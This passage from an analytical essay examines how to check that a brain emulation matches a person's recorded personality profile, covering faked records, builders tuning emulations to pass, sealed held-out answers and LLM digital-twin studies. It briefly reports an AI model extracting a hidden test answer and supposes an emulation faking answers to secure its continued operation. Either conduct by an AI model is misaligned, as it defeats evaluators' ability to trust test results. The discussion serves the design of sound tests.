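This comparison shows that a profile leaves almost everything about an emulation undetermined, but many of the emulation's parameters may hardly affect who the person is. Linssen and Koene give examples of biological processes whose effects might be very hard to detect in behaviour.

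Although the record is small, its 139 bits could easily identify a person, because about 33 bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number. But a passport number also identifies a person, and a copy of it reveals nothing about how they think. Similarly, a match on all 60 answers can show whose record the builder used without showing that the emulation has that person's mind.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also count bits, to work out how much a designer must tell a very capable AI system about what the designer wants. In their model, a message of *k* bits can convey at most *k* bits about the designer's preferences, and a safe objective would require an impractically long message. The second result depends on their assumptions about the system and its goals, but the limit on the message applies to a recorded profile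 too. If a builder's only information about a person is the answer sheet, the emulation can contain at most 139 bits about that person in particular. The builder can fill in the rest only from knowledge of people in general.

A scan would supply far more information, but matching the profile tests very little of it. Ordinary inconsistency reduces that further. If scores on two occasions are normally distributed and have a correlation of *r*, the information they share is

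−½ log₂(1 − r²)

At the BFI-2's average retest correlation of .80, a person's scores from two sittings share 0.74 bits of information per trait. Five unrelated traits would give about 3.7 bits, equivalent to learning which of 13 equally likely groups a person belongs to. The individual answers share more than the trait scores, but a tester who compares only the five scores and allows for variation between honest retests has a very coarse test.

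### Honest and faked records

All of this assumes that the record describes the person accurately. If the person faked it, the comparison can favour the wrong emulation.

Suppose a man's honest conscientiousness score is 3.2, but he faked heavily in a job application and scored 4.4. When people answer honestly on two tests, the standard deviation of the change in their scores is about 0.37 points, so suppose the tester accepts a gap of up to 0.75 between the emulation's score and the recorded one. Suppose also that a faithful emulation answers candidly and that its scores vary as much as an honest person's.

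| Record | Emulation | Expected score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (3.2) | Faithful, not tuned | 3.2 | 96% |
| Honest (3.2) | Tuned to the record | 3.2 | As high as the builder can make it |
| Faked (4.4) | Faithful, not tuned | 3.2 | 11% |
| Faked (4.4) | Tuned to the record | 4.4 | As high as the builder can make it |

If the recorded profile is honest and nobody has tuned the emulation to match it, the comparison works as its supporters intend. An altered emulation can still pass, because a bad scan might leave conscientiousness intact and damage something else.

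When the builder tunes the emulation to an honest record, its answers are right, but the tester learns little from them because the emulation could still be either faithful or altered.

When the record is faked and nobody tunes the emulation, a faithful copy may fail, depending on how much the man faked. If he inflated his record by the applicants' average of about 0.35 of a point, a faithful emulation would still pass 86 percent of the time. If he faked heavily, it would be more likely to fail.

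The worst case is when a man faked his recorded profile and the builder tuned the emulation to match it. The emulation then passes by claiming to be more conscientious than he was. If the tuning changed only its answers, the emulation misdescribes itself, much as he did. If the tuning also changed its behaviour, the tester has approved a different, more diligent person.

A builder could cause this with good intentions. If a faithful emulation fails the check and the team trusts the record, the obvious fix is to adjust the emulation until it passes, which would make it less faithful.

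The tester could instead ask the emulation to answer as if it were applying for a job. A faithful copy of a man who faked his answers the first time might fake them again in a similar way and match the old record. A match would be some evidence that the emulation presents itself as the man did, but not that the answers describe him.

A faithful emulation might also fake without being asked. If its legal status or continued operation depended on passing, it would have more at stake than most job applicants. It might remember describing itself as very tidy and decide to give the same answer.

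An honest record can also become misleading if the person changes after the upload. Linssen and Koene expect that people's personalities, needs and goals could change after they leave their biological bodies, so they suggest giving the first tests directly after the upload. If such a change came early enough to affect those tests, an accurate emulation could fail to match the record, and tuning it to match would remove a real change in the person.

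### Why detectors of faking don't transfer

Any detector that uses only the answers will give the same result for an honest person and for an emulation that copies that person's answers. If a social desirability scale wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people, it will also flag 5 percent of the emulations tuned to copy their records, so a flag doesn't change the odds that an emulation was tuned.

A tester who used response times instead would need to know how a faithful emulation's times should compare with the person's, and that could depend on the simulation's speed and how the emulation enters its answers. Training a classifier would require emulations already known to be faithful or tuned, and there are none.

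An overly close match is one statistical warning sign that does apply. If the change between honest retests has a standard deviation of 0.37 points and scores move in steps of one twelfth of a point, the chance of getting exactly the same conscientiousness total is about 9 percent. If the other four traits vary about as much and independently, the chance of repeating all five scores exactly is about 0.09⁵, or six in a million. An emulation that did so would more likely have copied the record than answered afresh.

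A careful builder could avoid a suspiciously close match by leaving gaps as large as honest people show. Testers who looked for this warning sign would then catch only builders who had optimized too far, and testers who insisted on the closest possible match would encourage builders to optimize too far.

### Scans, fitting and failed matches

Someone who wants to build an emulation from a brain scan could object that the emulation wouldn't need tuning to a profile, because a sufficiently detailed scan would contain whatever makes the person conscientious or anxious, and simulating it would produce the right answers. If the builder worked this way and never used the profile, a match would deserve as much weight as in the untuned example.

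Current methods are nowhere near that. The University of Warwick describes a full map of the connections in a human brain as far beyond what is technically and economically feasible. It suggests combining detailed microscopy of small regions with broader statistical mapping and whole-brain MRI. Anyone building an emulation that way would have to fill many gaps with estimates.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define whole brain emulation as matching a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, which requires both recordings of brain activity and a map of brain structure. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the announcement of their work, says that scientists rarely have both kinds of data from the same individual, and that passive recordings seldom determine a model's parameters uniquely, so researchers also need to disturb the brain and see what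 changes. Better technology could reduce these gaps, but for now they leave builders many parameters to adjust.

A builder could fill the gaps by fitting the model to recordings of brain activity instead of to the questionnaire. The profile would then remain a fairly independent check, as long as nobody used it to choose between fitted versions. The recordings can't entirely replace the profile, because researchers haven't agreed how closely a model must match them. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) says the field still lacks clear criteria for calling a model brain-like.

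Another objection is that fitting parameters is a normal, accepted part of science. Linssen and Koene expect that builders may have to fit and optimize parameters to get a simulated network to work, and weather models also have parameters fitted to past weather. But forecasters judge a model by how well it predicts weather they didn't use to fit it, because reproducing the old data doesn't show how accurate its forecasts will be.

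Whether fitting to a profile improves an emulation depends on whether the builder corrects the parameter that was wrong. Suppose a builder has set the strength of one kind of chemical signal too high throughout the brain, making the emulation more anxious than the person. To match the person's neuroticism score, the builder might correct that setting, which would also improve much of the emulation's other behaviour. Or the builder might weaken an unrelated process until the extra anxiety disappeared. The neuroticism score would then match, but the emulation would have two faults instead of one.

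An emulation tuned to repeat every recorded answer would also reproduce accidents, turning one day's mood or hesitation into a permanent trait. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treats this sort of overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its data, as an instance of Goodhart's law.

Even if a match proves little, a failure to match often indicates a bad emulation. Suppose again that 90 percent of faithful emulations match, and that builders tune half of the altered ones, so that 50 percent of all altered emulations match. Then 10 percent of faithful emulations and 50 percent of altered ones fail. If the odds were even beforehand, a failure lowers the chance that the emulation is faithful from 50 percent to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 17 percent. A match raises it only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64 percent, so a failure is more informative in this example.

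But if builders tune every altered emulation and 90 percent of them match, faithful and altered emulations fail equally often, so a failure isn't evidence either way. If tuning works so well that 99 percent of altered emulations match, a failure is evidence that the emulation is faithful, because 10 percent of faithful emulations fail and only 1 percent of altered ones do. If the two kinds were equally likely before the test, an emulation that failed would have a 91 percent chance of being faithful.

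That extreme case is unlikely, since builders will also make mistakes and some won't tune at all. Still, it shows that we should be careful about calling a test necessary. If one faithful emulation in ten fails, rejecting every failure would discard some accurate copies, and many more if the people recorded had faked their answers.

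## Ways to protect a recorded profile, and their limits

A recorded profile can mislead a tester because the person distorted it or because the builder tuned the emulation to match it. Psychologists have worked on the first problem for decades but have never had to deal with the second, because they test people rather than emulations. Most of their safeguards therefore make a profile more accurate without making it harder for a builder to match.

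### Choosing among equally attractive statements

A forced-choice format stops people from agreeing with every flattering statement. The test taker might have to rank these three invented statements from most to least like them:

- I finish what I start (conscientiousness).
- I stay calm under pressure (emotional stability).
- I make friends easily (extraversion).

On the BFI-2, an applicant could strongly agree with all three statements, but here they have to rank one last. If all three look equally good to an employer, no ranking makes a better impression than another, and the applicant may as well answer honestly. Test designers try to achieve this by having people rate how desirable each statement sounds and then grouping statements with similar ratings.

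Statements that sound equally good in general may not sound equally good for a particular job. Someone applying to be a pilot can guess that staying calm matters more than making friends. Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, found that people inflated traits relevant to the job more than other traits, even on forced-choice tests. People faked less on tests whose statements were balanced in desirability.

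Rankings are also harder to score than ratings. Suppose the statement ranked first earns 2 points for its trait, the second earns 1 and the last earns 0. Suppose also that two test takers, Dana and Eric, differ a great deal but rank the statements in the same order. They would get the same scores despite their differences.

| Trait | Dana's true level (1 to 5) | Eric's true level (1 to 5) | Points for each of them |
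|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Emotional stability | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Extraversion | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0 |

If they do the same in 20 such blocks, both end up with scores of 40, 20 and 0. Everyone's scores add up to 60, so the test shows which traits are strongest in a person but not whether one person has more of a trait than another. Psychologists call such scores ipsative.

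A fixed total also distorts the correlations between traits. If *k* scores each have variance σ² and always add up to the same total, the variance of the total is zero, so

kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ² = 0, which gives r = −1/(k − 1)

where *r* is the average correlation between the scores. With five traits it has to be −.25, even if the traits are unrelated in people.

Quasi-ipsative formats loosen the constraint so that totals can differ, for example by including statements that count toward no trait. Normative formats avoid it by having people choose between statements about the same trait. Psychologists can also use item response theory to estimate how much of each trait would best explain a person's choices.

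However, *It's All Relative* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) compared forced-choice tests with ordinary versions in 49 samples and found a trade-off. Balancing the statements' desirability made the scores more ipsative, and the more ipsative tests resisted faking better but measured the traits less well. Item response scoring didn't fully solve the problem unless some blocks contained statements that differed in desirability, which makes faking easier.

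This matters less for an emulation than for an employer, because the tester compares a person with a copy rather than Dana with Eric. But a fault that lowered all of an emulation's traits by the same amount could leave every ranking unchanged, and the tester would miss it.

### How much forcing reduces faking

Cao and Drasgow put the average inflation on forced-choice tests at d = 0.06. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, Martínez and Salgado (2021) report much larger effects for conscientiousness, with δ = 0.49 for quasi-ipsative formats and δ = 1.27 for ipsative ones. Here δ is d corrected for measurement error.

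The gap is partly because the figures describe different things. The 0.06 is an average over all traits and kinds of study, whereas the other two figures cover one easily faked trait in experiments where the same people answered honestly and then faked. Cao and Drasgow's own estimate for conscientiousness was 0.23, and they did not correct for measurement error.

The two teams also disagree about which data to trust. One Army study supplied more than 120,000 of the people in Cao and Drasgow's analysis. Its supposedly honest group took the personality test alongside real selection tests, and nobody told them that the results were only for research. Martínez and Salgado argue that both groups probably had a reason to fake. If so, the small difference between them is weak evidence about forced choice. They also object that Cao and Drasgow misclassified some formats and counted people who took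 a test twice as two people.

These criticisms are convincing, but Martínez and Salgado's conclusion that quasi-ipsative formats resist faking best is weaker than it looks.

| Comparison for conscientiousness (δ) | Ipsative | Quasi-ipsative |
|---|---|---|
| Same people, honest and faking | 1.27 (366 people) | 0.49 (3,332 people) |
| Different people in each group | 0.20 (588 people) | 0.64 (5,214 people) |
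| Real applicants | 0.15 (912 people) | 0.43 (93,840 people) |
| All kinds of study together | 0.32 | 0.43 |

The quasi-ipsative format does better in the first row, where the ipsative figure comes from six small samples, and worse in the others. Among real applicants, its uncorrected effect for conscientiousness was 0.35, hardly below the 0.37 that Martínez and Salgado give for ordinary questionnaires. The benefit was much clearer for emotional stability, where the effect was 0.05 compared with 0.34 for ordinary questionnaires.

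*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) makes a fairer comparison by pooling only studies that used forced-choice and ordinary versions of the same test. Faking raised forced-choice scores by d = 0.41 and ordinary scores by d = 0.75, and the increases were 0.61 and 0.99 for traits that were desirable in the situation. Forced choice therefore seems to remove somewhat less than half of the inflation. Its scores also predicted outcomes better than ordinary scores did when people were faking.

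A builder who can see the recorded answers can match forced choices as easily as ratings. Steering has already changed which statements a language model picks as describing itself. Forced choice also gives the builder less to match. Three statements can be ranked in six ways, so 60 statements in 20 blocks of three hold at most 20 × log₂ 6 ≈ 52 bits, compared with 139 bits for 60 ratings on a five-point scale.

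### Warnings against faking

A warning may tell test takers that the scorer can detect faking, that fakers will face consequences, or both. *Once Dishonest, Always Dishonest?* (Liu, 2020) describes a procedure that Fan and colleagues proposed in 2012. A computer looks for signs of faking early in the test, warns the people it flags, and gives them a chance to change how they answer.

Detection errors do less harm when they lead only to an early warning, because an honest person who gets one can carry on. The test in the earlier example caught 210 of 300 fakers. If half of those caught responded to a warning by answering honestly, 195 fakers would remain.

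The one-half figure is invented, and warnings don't always have that large an effect. At the retailer where a rumour had spread among managers, a warning reduced extreme answering by only about two percentage points. A warning is also a mild form of coaching, since it reveals that a detection method exists. If people then make fewer implausible claims, they may have become more honest or only more careful. We can call the warning a success only if their trait scores fall as well.

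Liu's data count against warning only people with a history of dishonesty. The 733 participants were applicants to graduate programmes at a Chinese university, who took a national entrance exam and later a personality test. Those who had cheated on the exam were no more likely to fake the test than those who hadn't, and the two groups responded similarly to a warning. By the same reasoning, a person's good reputation is weak evidence that their recorded profile is honest.

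Warnings affect only the person who makes the record. A builder who tunes to it afterwards gets a more honest target.

### Recording without stakes, more than once

The simplest protection against faking is to record the profile when nothing depends on it. Loy and colleagues analysed matched samples and found that personality scores predicted job performance more than twice as well when the stakes were low as when they were high.

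People who know that their record will be used to check an emulation have something at stake. They may hope the copy will be kinder than they are, or worry that relatives will read their answers. But the tester is in a better position than an employer, because honesty is in the person's own interest. The tester can truthfully explain that flattering answers may cause an accurate copy to fail the check. Keeping the answers from the family would also help.

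Repeating the questionnaire addresses a different weakness, which is that honest answers vary from one sitting to the next. Suppose the person and the emulation each take the BFI-2 four times and the tester compares their averages. If the random errors are independent and neither of them really changes, the standard deviation of the difference is halved, because √4 = 2. For conscientiousness, it falls from about 0.37 points to about 0.185.

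If the person and the emulation each take the questionnaire four times instead of once, the tester can lower the largest acceptable gap between their average scores from 0.75 to 0.375 points without failing faithful emulations more often. An altered emulation whose true score is 0.75 points too low would then pass only about 2 percent of the time, instead of half the time.

Repetition also shows which individual answers are steady. Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 people in the United States answering more than 500 questions, includes repeat answers to some questions from a later wave. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, looked at 600 pairs of original and repeat answers, in which 30 people said whether they would buy each of 20 products at a given price. The two answers matched in 85 percent of cases.

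If a person exaggerates by the same amount every time, repeating the questionnaire will produce a consistent record that is still wrong. Repetition also doesn't stop a builder from matching an emulation to the record. It gives the builder a more precise target and shows how much the answers vary, so the builder can imitate that variation and avoid a suspiciously exact match.

### Ratings by people who know the person

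Friends and relatives can describe a job applicant, and they don't want the job themselves. They may still flatter the applicant, especially if the applicant chose them, but a faked self-description should disagree with their descriptions.

One acquaintance's rating is not precise enough to expose most faking. In Soto and John's study, self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings of conscientiousness correlated .53. If someone rates himself 1.5 standard deviations above average, an acquaintance should rate him about 0.53 × 1.5 = 0.8 standard deviations above average. Ratings will vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.53²) = 0.85. If his acquaintance rates him as average, he may have faked, but about 17 percent of honest people with the same self-rating would be rated that low or lower. Averaging several acquaintances' ratings would help if they don't all share the same mistaken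 view.

Observers could do more by spending time with the emulation, rating its personality, and comparing it with the person they remember. This could expose a builder who had changed only the emulation's questionnaire answers, because the observers would judge what it did and how it talked. Contreras's human raters, for example, noticed differences in language models' behaviour that did not appear in the models' self-descriptions.

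Unlike the earlier safeguards, this one works at least partly against both a dishonest person and a builder. But friends who want the person back may overlook differences, and a builder with years of the person's messages could reproduce the jokes and turns of phrase that friends notice first while getting rarer and more important behaviour wrong.

### Sealing part of the record

In machine learning, developers test a model on data they kept out of its training, and the same idea would work with a profile. The person answers several hundred questions, and an independent custodian gives some of the answers to the builder and seals the rest. After the builder has finished, the emulation answers the held-out items, which are the questions whose answers were sealed.

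Sealing answers guards only against the builder of the emulation. It does not prevent faking, since a person can distort sealed answers as easily as open ones.

The custodian could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the sealed answers, so that anyone can later check that the answers haven't been altered. But ten answers on a five-point scale have fewer than 10 million possible combinations, and a builder could compute the hash of each one until it found a match. Appending a long random number to the answers before computing the hash prevents this. The record itself should be kept where the builder can't reach it, particularly if the builder is an AI system, because GPT-5.6 Sol has extracted a hidden answer during a test.

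Testing must not reveal the answers either. If the tester reports how many of 60 sealed answers each submitted version matched, the builder can change one answer at a time and watch whether the total rises or falls. Each question has four other possible answers, so at most 240 further submissions would recover the whole record. A pass-or-fail result reveals less, but with enough attempts the builder could still select a version that passes by luck, so a sealed set is best used once.

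Sealing a second sitting of the same questionnaire would be nearly useless, because a builder who had copied the answers from the first would match the second about as well as the person does.

### Predicting the sealed answers

Even with different questions, a builder may be able to work out answers it hasn't seen from those it has. For example, someone who reports frequent mood swings will probably also report stress.

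Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, tested how far this goes, using data from 816 people in China. They gave language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each person's answers to 20 Big Five statements. They then had the models answer, as that person, nine other questionnaires on subjects such as anxiety, coping, resilience and attitudes to risk.

In the main result, the correlations between scales in the models' answers closely followed those in the human answers, with R² above 0.88. This means the models reproduced which traits go together, but not that they could tell which people had which traits. A model can correctly predict that anxious people tend to report more stress and still be wrong about how stressed a particular anxious person is.

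For individuals, the average correlation between predicted and real scores was .37 to .44 across the five models with detailed results, so the predictions accounted for only 14 to 20 percent of the variation between people. The paper's claim that models can "precisely predict" individuals' traits is much stronger than these results support. The language models came close to the accuracy of statistical methods trained directly on these people's answers, so twenty answers may not contain enough information for more capable models to do much better.

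An example shows how much this accuracy would help the builder of an altered emulation. Suppose the custodian seals scores on nine unrelated scales, each with a retest correlation of .80. The tester accepts a gap of up to two standard deviations of honest change on each scale, so a faithful emulation passes a single scale 95 percent of the time and all nine 66 percent of the time. The builder makes the altered emulation's score on every scale match the best available prediction. The last column assumes even odds beforehand and normally distributed scores.

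| Correlation of predictions with sealed scores | Altered emulation passes one scale | Passes all nine | Chance that an emulation passing all nine is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing the average) | 79% | 13% | 84% |
| .20 | 80% | 14% | 83% |
| .44 | 84% | 21% | 76% |
| .77 | 95% | 66% | 50% |

At the accuracy in Liu, Lu and colleagues' study, the sealed scales would still offer protection. That protection disappears when the predictions correlate about .77 with the sealed scores, which is slightly below the retest correlation. The builder has this small advantage because a faithful emulation's answers vary between sittings, as a person's do, while the builder's best guess stays the same.

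That steadiness might also help a tester detect faking. The models' answers were more consistent with one another than people's were (average internal consistency of .87, compared with .75). A tester who knew how much the original person's answers usually conflicted could check whether the emulation's conflicted as much, but this check would stop working once builders learned to add some inconsistency.

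### New questions and choices

The nine questionnaires in that study overlap a good deal with the Big Five, so predicting them is fairly easy. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They gave a language model a person's answers to more than 500 questions from Twin-2K-500 to create a "digital twin" of that person. The real people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job.

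| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | .629 | .00 |
| No personal information | .734 | .08 |
| 14 demographic facts | .746 | .15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | .748 | .20 |

Accuracy is one minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 1 − 1/6 = .83. Accuracy barely rose when hundreds of answers about a person were added to their age, sex, politics and similar facts. The correlation improved more but stayed low.

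Earlier results had looked much better. The first test of Twin-2K-500 found 72 percent accuracy, which was 88 percent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. But random answers score .63 in Peng and colleagues' studies, and the first test had no comparison with demographic facts alone. In the Stanford project, agents built from two-hour interviews reached 85 percent of people's own consistency on a large social survey. The project also reported a much higher correlation, but it was calculated across questions for each person. Some statements get more agreement than others from almost everyone, so even a generic set of answers will correlate with a real person's.

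The purchase choices in Deng and colleagues' study are closer to behaviour, although people only said what they would buy. Given each person's survey answers, a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicted 57 percent of the choices correctly in one wave and 56 percent in the other. A method that used only seven survey questions, about restraint in spending and a liking for unusual brands, raised both figures to about 62 or 63 percent. Larger models given all the answers didn't reliably do better than the small one.

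People agreed with their own earlier choices 85 percent of the time, so sealed choices can help distinguish a faithful emulation from an altered one that relies on less accurate predictions. Suppose the custodian seals 20 choices and the emulation has to match at least 15. If the choices are independent, a faithful emulation passes 93 percent of the time, and an altered one whose predictions are 62.5 percent accurate passes 18 percent of the time.

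The studies use different measures, so their figures can't be ranked exactly. But models predict people's answers to related questionnaires better than their answers to new and varied questions, and they predict people's purchase choices much less accurately than people repeat their own. Sealed choices therefore probably protect a profile better than another personality questionnaire would. None of these studies measured what people went on to do, so the evidence about real behaviour is even weaker.

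### Choosing what to seal

Some behaviour is a poor test of whether an emulation matches a particular person, because nearly everyone shows it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with Twin-2K-500 and found that digital twins can reproduce people's average responses while revealing little about which individuals differ from the average. They point out that shuffling the simulated answers among participants would leave the average unchanged. An emulation that falls for a well-known bias shows only that it resembles people in general, which a builder can achieve with any good language model.

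The custodian should instead favour answers that are unusual for someone with the rest of the person's profile. One way to find them is to have a model predict every sealed answer from the open ones and see which it gets wrong. Some of those answers will reflect slips or passing moods, which a faithful emulation wouldn't reproduce, so the custodian should keep only answers that the person repeated in a second sitting.

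If the set contained only answers that the model failed to predict, a builder who knew this could run a similar model on the yes-or-no questions and give the opposite of each prediction. Mixing in answers that the model predicted correctly removes this shortcut but makes the set a little easier.

### A builder with rich data about the person

The builder of a real emulation would have far more to work with than 500 survey answers, perhaps including a brain scan, decades of messages, purchase records and recordings of conversations. Some of the sealed answers would also be in that material. A sealed question about whether the person would buy a certain fruit juice is useless if the builder has the shopping receipts, and so is a question about a private opinion the person gave in an email.

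More data hasn't reliably made predictions better. In Deng and colleagues' study, seven well-chosen survey questions gave better predictions than a full transcript, and Wang and colleagues found that newer models and richer information improved some results but not others. Both studies tested language models working from survey answers. No experiment has tested prediction from a detailed brain scan, which would contain much of what produces those answers.

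Forced-choice questions, warnings, low stakes and repeated sittings still make the record more truthful, but they don't make it harder for such a builder to produce a match. A sealed record stays useful only for answers that aren't stored anywhere else, and only while the builder predicts them less accurately than the person would repeat them. Answers that are unusual but that the person gives consistently should stay useful longest.

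A tester can put the emulation in situations that the person never faced. The builder then has no recorded answer to copy, but the tester has none to compare against and must rely on friends' judgement of what the person would have done. Exact scoring requires a record of the person's own response, and a builder with enough access may find that record.

If a builder could predict every sealed answer and satisfy every observer as well as the person would, its emulation would behave like the person in everything the tester had checked. It could still differ in ways nobody had thought to test, or behave differently after the testing ended.
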